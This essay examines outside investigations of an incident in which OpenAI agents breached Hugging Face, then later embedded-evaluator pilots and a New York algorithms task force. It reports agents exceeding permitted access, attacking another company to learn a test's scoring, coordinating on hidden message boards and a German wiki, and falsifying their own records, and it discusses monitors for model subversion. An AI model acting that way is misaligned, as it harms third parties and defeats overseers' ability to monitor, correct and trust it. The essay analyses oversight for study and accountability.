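OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told Wijk and colleagues that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed in public, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question is reasonable, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because outsiders had designed the test.

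Under the agreement, the investigators could not examine three other topics on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its planned remedies, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

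The investigators read the logs on OpenAI's premises. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask staff for each set of data. On the first visit they received about 285 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. OpenAI staff had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used, but the full set arrived late on the last day.

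On the second visit, the investigators checked how much relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could find the senders of only three of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

The investigators had already asked for broader data on 3 August, while offering to continue without it if they could publish a description of the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble. On 7 August the investigators sent OpenAI a draft warning that they might have missed important events. Five days later OpenAI offered them a more complete set. On their last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to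 about 1,300. This time they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set.

The warning may have persuaded OpenAI, which would otherwise have had to defend an outside report based on less than a third of the activity. Or OpenAI may simply have needed those days to collect the data. The extra visits did improve the findings. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, and every graph in the published report uses data from that visit.

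#### The missing model and the AI that read the logs

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just hacked another company, but it ruled out the most obvious experiment, changing the model's circumstances slightly to see whether it did the same thing again.

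Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, to read them. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". At one point the model overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the agent's point of view, so its summaries could make misconduct look more innocent than it was.

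GPT-5.6 Sol was also the second model in the incident, running about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. Another company's model could have read a sample of the same logs as a useful check, though OpenAI might well have refused to show its research secrets to a competitor's product.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free computing credits. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or $67,000 for each day on site. OpenAI also raised their rate limit on its model tenfold between the first and third visits. Refusing a fee made METR less dependent on OpenAI, but the investigation still relied on the company because a nonprofit would struggle to find that much money at a few days' notice, and even an outsider with the money would have needed OpenAI to raise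 the limit.

### The redactions and footnote five

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

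Readers can usually see where OpenAI made cuts, because the investigators worked with the company on wording to mark them. To cover any cuts they could not describe, the investigators state on the first page that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. They could not honestly have said this if OpenAI had insisted on hiding an important cut. This safeguard is clever, but it relies on the investigators' judgement of what was important, which nobody else can check.

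OpenAI also commented on the drafts in several rounds between 2 and 24 August. The investigators made corrections in response and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Ordinary editing involves all of these, so the changes don't by themselves prove that OpenAI co-opted the investigators.

However, Wijk and colleagues explain in their fifth footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They were aware during the investigation that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and they admit that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

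Investigators rarely admit to this kind of pressure in print, as these did. Most evidence about dependence comes from comparisons, such as the audit experiment in Gujarat. The investigators do not mention any threat from OpenAI, but the pressure could exist without one, because any AI company can refuse to let outsiders investigate its next incident.

An investigator who cares only about safety might still soften a report, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a blunt paragraph about a company's mistakes would do 1 unit of good, but publishing it would make another company 5 percentage points less likely to admit investigators after its next incident. If that later investigation would be worth 40 units, publishing the paragraph would lose 2 units on average (0.05 × 40) and gain 1, so the investigator would leave it out. If investigators had a legal right to enter, as supporters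 of a federal investigator propose, publishing the paragraph would not reduce their access, and they would include it.

Each such decision may be defensible, but together they would make every published account gentler than the evidence warrants. Companies would then learn less from each other's accidents, and the public would underestimate the problem. The calculation also depends on numbers nobody knows. If companies would admit outsiders anyway, perhaps because refusing looks worse, investigators gain nothing by being less candid.

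Every sentence in the report could be true despite the footnote. An accurate investigator can still choose a milder word, move an awkward fact to a footnote or accept a cut without arguing. The footnote gives little reason to doubt the number of agents, which would be hard to soften, but more reason to discount the report's praise for OpenAI, including its statement that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". Because the footnote doesn't identify the decisions it refers to, readers can't correct for them. Comparing the drafts with the published report would show how much changed, but the drafts are not public.

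### What the outsiders found

Wijk and colleagues established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, and didn't state in the main text how many agents took part.

The outsiders also corrected the public account of why the agents attacked. Journalists had understood that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, a mistake Platformer's columnist admitted repeating. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Some agents may have had that aim, but the disagreement shows why a second account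 was worth having, since an operator can misunderstand an accident even when it is honest about it.

OpenAI's own report reveals more about the company's failings than the outside investigators' report does. Its account starts in April, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to an internal system. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but the people on call advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The outside investigators could not assess any of these decisions because the quality of OpenAI's response was outside their scope.

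OpenAI's report also describes how agents gained control of part of the company's own cloud systems on 19 July. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for this part of the story. The company says it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it, so they could not test OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face.

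Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noticed that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The investigators only summarised them. Without the wording, other researchers cannot easily repeat the test or judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

#### The German website

A week after both reports appeared, a separate group of researchers disclosed agent activity that the agreed scope had left out. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd. In late August they had searched the internet for traces of AI agents and found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German website for programmers, according to Reuters. Agents had been using the site as another message board.

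According to software blogger Simon Willison, the agents began posting on 24 May, made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June, and stopped on 22 June. The period OpenAI had chosen for the outside investigation began four days later. It included one more burst of edits, on 1 and 2 July, but these concerned a different topic.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This is a fair reading of the agreement. But METR had wanted to ask whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern, and thousands of posts by agents on someone else's website would have been highly relevant to that question.

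It is less clear whether OpenAI drew the boundaries to keep the website out. According to Blumenthal's letter to the company, the researchers who found the website suspect that OpenAI knew about it by June and cut off the agents' access. Nolan (2026) also reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. If so, some people at OpenAI knew about the website when the company agreed on the scope on 29 July. But those people may not have negotiated the scope, and OpenAI's stated reason for starting on 26 June does not depend on the website.

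Wijk and colleagues had nearly made the same discovery. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues reported this in a footnote but could not pursue it under the agreement. Von Arx and Byrd had no such agreement, and they did not need OpenAI's permission because the posts were on the open web.

Others soon joined the search. By 9 September independent researchers had found 12 more affected websites, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers finding still more. They generally attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents but could not always prove it. Outsiders could see what the agents had posted but not the instructions, reasoning or internal records behind it. OpenAI and the outsiders each had evidence that would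 have helped the other, and only OpenAI could have had both kinds.

### The argument over the terms

On 3 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the investigators to data from a single week, according to Blumenthal's letter. The claim about a single week is right in practice, because virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, although the agreed period lasted 18 days. "Dictated" is a little unfair, since most of the questions resembled METR's own and OpenAI supplied much more data than it had first offered, though OpenAI alone could decide whether to supply it.

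Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested, why it had limited the period, and whether it had given them data about the German website. Wijk and colleagues had already answered part of this. OpenAI did not at first provide the broader data they asked for on 3 August, but it provided most of it later in the month. The website fell outside the agreed subject, and most of its posts came before the agreed period, but only OpenAI can explain why it wanted those limits.

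OpenAI does not appear to have answered Blumenthal publicly. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that other lawmakers had sent OpenAI separate queries. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

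OpenAI answered a group of House Democrats by promising closer monitoring and a way to shut AI systems down automatically, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. One of the Democrats, Greg Casar, had asked for the logs. In its reply of 31 August, OpenAI instead referred him to published accounts, including the METR and Redwood report. Casar (2026) objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release".

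A real drawback of a limited investigation is that the operator can respond to people who want more by pointing to the report and suggesting that the matter has already been examined. But Casar also used the report against OpenAI, citing its count of 1,200 agents, its finding that none of them had alerted a human, and its list of topics that OpenAI had kept out of scope. Without the investigation, he would have had much less to ask about.

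In the arrangement's defence, OpenAI did not have to let anyone in, and many companies would have waited months and then published a summary by their lawyers. OpenAI admitted outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way, nine of its researchers answered their questions at some length, and it supplied more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. Wijk and colleagues praised all this, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith by working with outside experts. Even if readers discount the praise because of the footnote, the data was unusually detailed.

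Both sides are largely right because they compare the investigation with different things. It was much better than the usual alternative, in which only the company examines its own accident, though much narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI deserves some credit for volunteering information, but because it did so voluntarily, it could refuse the same access next time.

#### Did the investigators go quiet?

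The investigators do not fit the usual picture of co-opted critics. Within days of publication, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. METR's president testified at the Senate hearing Altman had declined to attend, and METR published the full testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

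Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, also criticised OpenAI. Blumenthal's letter cites his warning that technical changes in GPT-6 Astra could make similar investigations harder. The investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to understand what the agents were trying to do. If newer models do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read, even complete access to the transcripts would reveal less.

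These public criticisms are fairly strong evidence that the arrangement did not silence METR or Redwood. They do not show that the report was as blunt as it would have been without the arrangement. Cotra and Shlegeris could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but neither could publish confidential details from OpenAI's logs to support an argument. An outside investigator may remain an outspoken critic in general but still hold back on the subject where the evidence is best.

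### What power did the investigators have?

| Question | Answer for this investigation |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the members? | OpenAI invited the investigators, and each return visit needed a new invitation |
| Who pays? | OpenAI paid no fee but supplied about $400,000 in computing credits |
| What can they see without OpenAI's consent? | Only public information |
| Can they publish without its approval? | They could describe the general scope and terms; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
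| What must OpenAI do when they object? | Nothing |

These answers are nearly as weak as those for Northgate's advisory council, yet the investigators produced 91 pages of evidence, which OpenAI's critics quickly used. Much of the difference came from the investigators' right to describe the terms of their access. Because of it, readers know which questions METR wanted to ask but could not, and a company considering a narrower agreement must expect the public to learn about its limits. Granting this right places little burden on a company, and any outside investigator should insist on it.

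It is harder to find evidence that the investigation changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and the internal model on 25 July, before the investigators arrived. It also announced a slowdown in AI development before their report came out. TechSpot's *OpenAI is slowing down AI development after rogue agents incidents* raised the question of how much a threat of action from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced that decision. OpenAI had seen early drafts of the outside report by then, and these may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

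An implementation rate also can't be calculated, because remedies were out of scope and the investigators gave OpenAI no list of recommendations. OpenAI says their assessment informed its own analysis. The most specific change in the company's behaviour that followed their work was modest. OpenAI collected nearly all the transcripts of the attack after the investigators warned that the ones they had covered only a minority of it.

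## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

The researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and had no right to return. Within weeks of their report, several AI companies were offering outsiders longer stays. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models, data and staff. The role resembles that of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, while embedded evaluators are there because the company agreed to it.

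Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for embedding. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that outsiders have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on details of a company's procedures that an outsider can't discover by questioning the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of the model.

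### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, put their names to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a network of 12 organisations that assess AI systems. Its open letter set five conditions:

1. A company must not own or govern its evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on what they find. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
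2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for cuts only during a limited period, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
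4. The company must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including to its tools and offices, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.

The August report on the Hugging Face attack would have looked different under these conditions, because OpenAI could remove almost anything from it that was not already public. David Duvenaud, a signatory who once led an evaluations team at Anthropic, said companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

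The Forum did not specify how long evaluators should stay. Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear process for escalating concerns. Continuous assessment matters because a company can behave well during a visit it knows will end in six weeks.

The evaluators' independence is open to dispute. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes funding from the effective altruism movement and people who move between the Forum's members and the industry. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Past industry work is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove bias, and it also helps evaluators know where to look for problems.

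*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raises more specific objections to AEF-1, the Forum's 2025 standard for outside evaluations. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a job at the company while assessing it. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 doesn't address an evaluator's fear that the company won't invite her back. OpenAI's protocols for its own programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may deal with some job offers, but disclosure can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back.

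### What the companies promised

Anthropic acted first. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 12 September that outsiders would have permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices. On the same day, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". The Forum's letter also cites calls by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft to embed evaluators.

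These promises came while the industry was under heavy criticism, which is when Selznick would have expected companies to offer seats. They were also unusually easy to check. Anyone can compare an evaluator's access with an employee's, whereas a promise to "listen to experts" has no obvious test.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's own tests are poor, since publishing that would not help an attacker much. On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding "may not amount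 to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions.

### The four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls pilots, differ considerably.

Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They are looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. Their job is to test four claims:

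- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- It has not happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage of this work, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and to training data, test results, monitoring systems, computing power and researchers who could explain them. Apollo will publish two reports.

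Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a smaller task. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce's staff will judge whether OpenAI's internal tests are good at detecting deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They can read the reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can run some of their own tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

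OpenAI said that it and METR "intend to conduct" a first assessment covering OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR would be able to set its own priorities within that run, test saved versions of the model, and read records of its behaviour, looking for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. The two also had a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.

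Of the four assessors, Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models, least resembles an outside evaluator. Its researchers will help to monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work might improve safety more than a critical report would, but it is a service to the operator. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the reported interest would make Goodfire a past takeover target of the company it is assessing.

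#### How the terms compare

| | Asked for or promised in September | Granted in November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees (the Forum); "employee-like" (Altman) | Selected models and records; Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's |
| Length | Continuous (GovAI) | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one to one | Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance |
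| Publication | Findings and evidence, with narrow grounds for cuts | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports; OpenAI can request cuts of confidential material, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Describing the limits | Full openness about terms and access | Apollo and Transluce can explain the limits and how cuts affected their conclusions |
| Reaching the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee, which will get its unredacted findings |

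OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

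OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is partly right, since the Forum acknowledged in its letter that far more work is needed. But the letter had been public for two months when OpenAI announced its terms, and OpenAI could have adopted more of it.

OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. If these terms do satisfy the Accord, then the Accord requires less than Altman had offered on his own. A claim by OpenAI to have met its commitments therefore warrants caution, because the company can choose which commitment to count.

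The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most damaging restriction. One such model ran nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the August investigators had worked under Transluce's contract, they could have reported most of the attack to OpenAI's directors but not to the public.

In other respects the November terms are better than the summer's. OpenAI did not let the August investigators ask how training produced the agents' behaviour, but training is now the main subject for both METR and Apollo. Transluce will also report which extra data it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Its full findings will go to the committee, the only body discussed here that can halt a release. The committee otherwise depends heavily on what OpenAI's managers tell it, so a second source of information could make that power more useful if the directors read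 the report and act on it.

### Apollo's complaint

Apollo publicly objected to the pilot less than three weeks after it began. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called the new complaint a mischaracterisation, Faisal reported on 5 December in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

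OpenAI could argue that Apollo is getting what the published terms allow, since it had promised "selected" models and "relevant" data and had listed access only for the first of two stages. But Apollo had announced that it would assess models throughout training, testing and internal use. Examining one part of one model's training cannot show whether models misbehaved while OpenAI's staff were using them.

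A clean report is weaker evidence when the evaluator has seen less of the training. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a model tried to subvert its developers once during training, and that an evaluator who saw all of the training would notice the attempt 80% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance of an attempt falls to about 17%. An equally skilled evaluator who saw only a tenth of the training would notice an attempt just 8% of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 48%, so her report gives readers almost no evidence about whether there was an attempt.

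An evaluator who finds an attempt has alarming evidence whether access was broad or narrow. Narrow access therefore weakens a clean report much more than an alarming one, which gives an honest company its own reason to grant wider access. A less scrupulous company could still advertise the clean report and hope that nobody asks about the other nine tenths. Apollo's right to describe its limits is valuable because it makes that tactic risky.

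### The dismissed researchers

By early October OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with METR. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates the companies' control, since outsiders on their own found the agents' posts on the German website. However, only employees can see what happens inside the company.

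OpenAI has a real interest in keeping secrets. Information about an unreleased model can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and a company that ignored leaks to people it liked would find it hard to punish any others. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared, whether it concerned a danger that OpenAI was hiding, and whether they had first tried to raise it internally. The fact that the recipient was sympathetic does not settle these questions. OpenAI dismissed the alleged sources but kept working with METR, the alleged recipient. Six weeks later it announced new assessments with METR, offering the organisation more access.

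Whoever was right, other employees will probably draw a lesson from this. Accident investigators have often depended on people like Bert Dunn, whose ignored warning about cooling water became important evidence after Three Mile Island. An evaluator with access to every document may still need a worried engineer to tell her which one to read.

The November agreements make that conversation difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before saying anything of substance, NPR reports. There is a further rule about what approved employees reveal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in October:

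1. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone.
2. It can look for independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's logs, if those logs are within its access.
3. Otherwise it can ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming the fact.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

The rule has a decent justification, because people misremember things and gossip is a poor basis for a safety report. It would work well for facts the company is willing to admit. But asking OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact could alert managers that somebody has talked, and only a few approved employees could have been the source. After the dismissals, an engineer might reasonably decide to keep quiet. Evaluators could reduce this risk by asking for logs that cover many weekends, so that the request does not point to one conversation.

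### The same test for every company

OpenAI has attracted much of this criticism because its assessors published their terms in detail. Critics could not quote restrictive clauses from a company that signed no contracts or kept them secret. It is fairer to compare the companies that made the promise by whether each has named its evaluators, let them start work, and allowed them to publish something it would have preferred to keep quiet.

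OpenAI has named four organisations for its pilots, and at least one has begun, but none of the pilots has yet produced a report. Anthropic promised more, because its arrangement is meant to be "permanent". On 5 November METR also published a substantial outside assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. NPR describes the concern that followed, including calls for new regulation.

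That report counts in Anthropic's favour, but less than it seems to. Amodei had been arguing since September that AI was advancing dangerously fast, and he later proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Evidence of rapid progress supported the case he was already making. A report that Anthropic's safeguards did not work would be a harder test of its openness. One assessment, however frank, can't show that access is permanent, which will take years and probably at least one serious disagreement to establish.

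The calls by Musk, Hassabis and Nadella carry less weight than either company's record. A chief executive's post doesn't give evaluators access to the company, and much can change between the post and the contract, as happened after Altman's post. If Google, Microsoft or Musk's company offers terms, readers can check them against the table above.

### Informed critics or dependent ones?

On the hopeful reading, embedded evaluators are critics who can see training records and internal tests that outsiders never could, so a company can no longer dismiss their objections as uninformed. They can publish reports under their own names and tell readers what the company withheld. They can also use a narrow first contract to negotiate better terms, and Transluce already expects a follow-up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access.

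A sceptic would say the same follow-up gives Transluce a reason to soften its criticism. Its six weeks end in mid-January, and the details of the next assessment, which could bring a bigger contract, are not final. Its staff could therefore be writing about OpenAI's failings while negotiating to return. METR's investigators admitted in August that worries about future access had affected their drafting, even though they had no contract to renew.

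Transluce has also accepted terms below the standard it helped set. Transluce's *Governance* states that the organisation founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, and its chief executive signed the September letter asking for the level of access a highly privileged employee has. By 13 November, Transluce had agreed to much less. When a critic accepts less than she demanded, it becomes harder for anyone else to insist on the original demand. Still, Transluce openly announced the shortfall itself, which a fully co-opted organisation would have little reason to do.

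Apollo's behaviour is the best evidence so far against the sceptical view that these arrangements co-opt critics. It accused OpenAI of narrowing the work three months before the pilot was due to end, risking annoying the company while its team still depended on it for access. The November announcement also did not quiet many other critics, since much of the coverage was about Altman's broken promise. But OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators describe their access, and a damaging finding would be harder to publish than a complaint about the terms.

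The reports due in 2027 will be more informative. The hopeful reading would gain support if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss a common kind of deception and published enough examples for other researchers to check. A list of "opportunities for improvement" would support neither reading, since OpenAI's tests may be good. Transluce's log of refused requests will help readers judge, but it may leave out requests that Transluce never made because it expected a refusal. A high approval rate would also mean little if the most important request was refused.

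OpenAI's next steps may be better evidence than the report itself. Renewing the contract after a friendly report would not help decide between the two theories, because both predict it. If OpenAI cancels the follow-up just after a harsh report, the sceptics will have strong evidence, and the other three assessors will notice. The company might have innocent reasons for cancelling, such as a security problem or a lack of staff, so it would help if the contract required it to give its reasons in writing. The most convincing evidence for the other side would be an offer of wider access to an evaluator who has just embarrassed the company.

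In the Gujarat trial, the same audit firm reported more truthfully at factories that could not dismiss it. A similar comparison could be made for METR without waiting for a scandal, because it now assesses more than one AI company and its contracts will come up for renewal at different times. If its reports are consistently gentler on whichever company is deciding whether to invite it back, readers will have reason to suspect the arrangement rather than the evaluators' character. The companies' models differ more than chimney readings do, so the comparison would require many reports, and someone other than METR would have to make it.

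## Bodies overseeing government algorithms and surveillance

Police departments and welfare offices are operators too, and their dealings with overseers leave a better public record than those of AI companies. Boards usually vote in public and publish minutes, and agencies have to answer many requests for documents, so researchers can compare what advisers recommended with what officials did.

### New York's missing list

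In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca proposed requiring city agencies to publish the source code of the algorithms they used to police, impose penalties and target services. Civil rights groups were already fighting the police department over secret surveillance tools. Two weeks later, an investigation by ProPublica and The New York Times revealed that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm to analyse DNA in thousands of criminal cases.

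City officials objected that publishing the code would create security risks and help people game the systems. According to Richardson's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a narrower draft that autumn would have required a public list of the systems and created a task force to study them. The final version dropped the list and kept the task force, and the council passed it 47 to 0.

Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the Automated Decision Systems Task Force in May 2018. Its chairs came from city government, and its members included several experts whom campaigners had recommended. Members from outside government repeatedly asked which systems the city used. In April 2019, two of them complained to the city council that the city had not identified "even a single system" (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). They had been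 developing a standard form for agencies to describe their algorithms, but the city made the task force abandon it. They wanted the council to give members legal authority to request information if the city still refused. At the same hearing, one of the chairs confirmed that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems.

The law defined an automated decision system so broadly that it might include a spreadsheet formula, so the city could argue that a complete list was impractical. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a member who wanted to keep the broad definition because what matters is how an agency uses a tool. But the broad definition doesn't explain why members had to wait so long to see a few obvious examples. That April the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, published its own list, compiled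 from news reports and public documents.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) eventually reviewed four examples, from the police, fire, education and transport departments. Its final report, that November, recommended a central office to guide agencies. Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report did not recommend them.

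De Blasio created the post of algorithms officer on the day the report came out, so the task force would score well on a count of adopted recommendations. But Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who had served on the task force, said the report "could have been written without a task force convened", according to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019). Rashida Richardson, who edited *Confronting Black Boxes*, called the new post an effort by the city "to seem like they did something", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019).

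*Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report that outside groups wrote as an alternative to the official one, came out in December 2019 with detailed recommendations for individual agencies. Its endorsers included Whittaker. She and other members had kept criticising the city, so the task force did not silence them. The campaigners' more tangible loss was the list, which the council removed from the bill when it created the task force. Nobody knows whether the bill could have passed with the list intact. The algorithms officer later published a short list of tools for 2020, and a 2022 law made such reports annual, but the task force, which had needed the list for its recommendations, had disbanded long before.

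### San Diego's refusals

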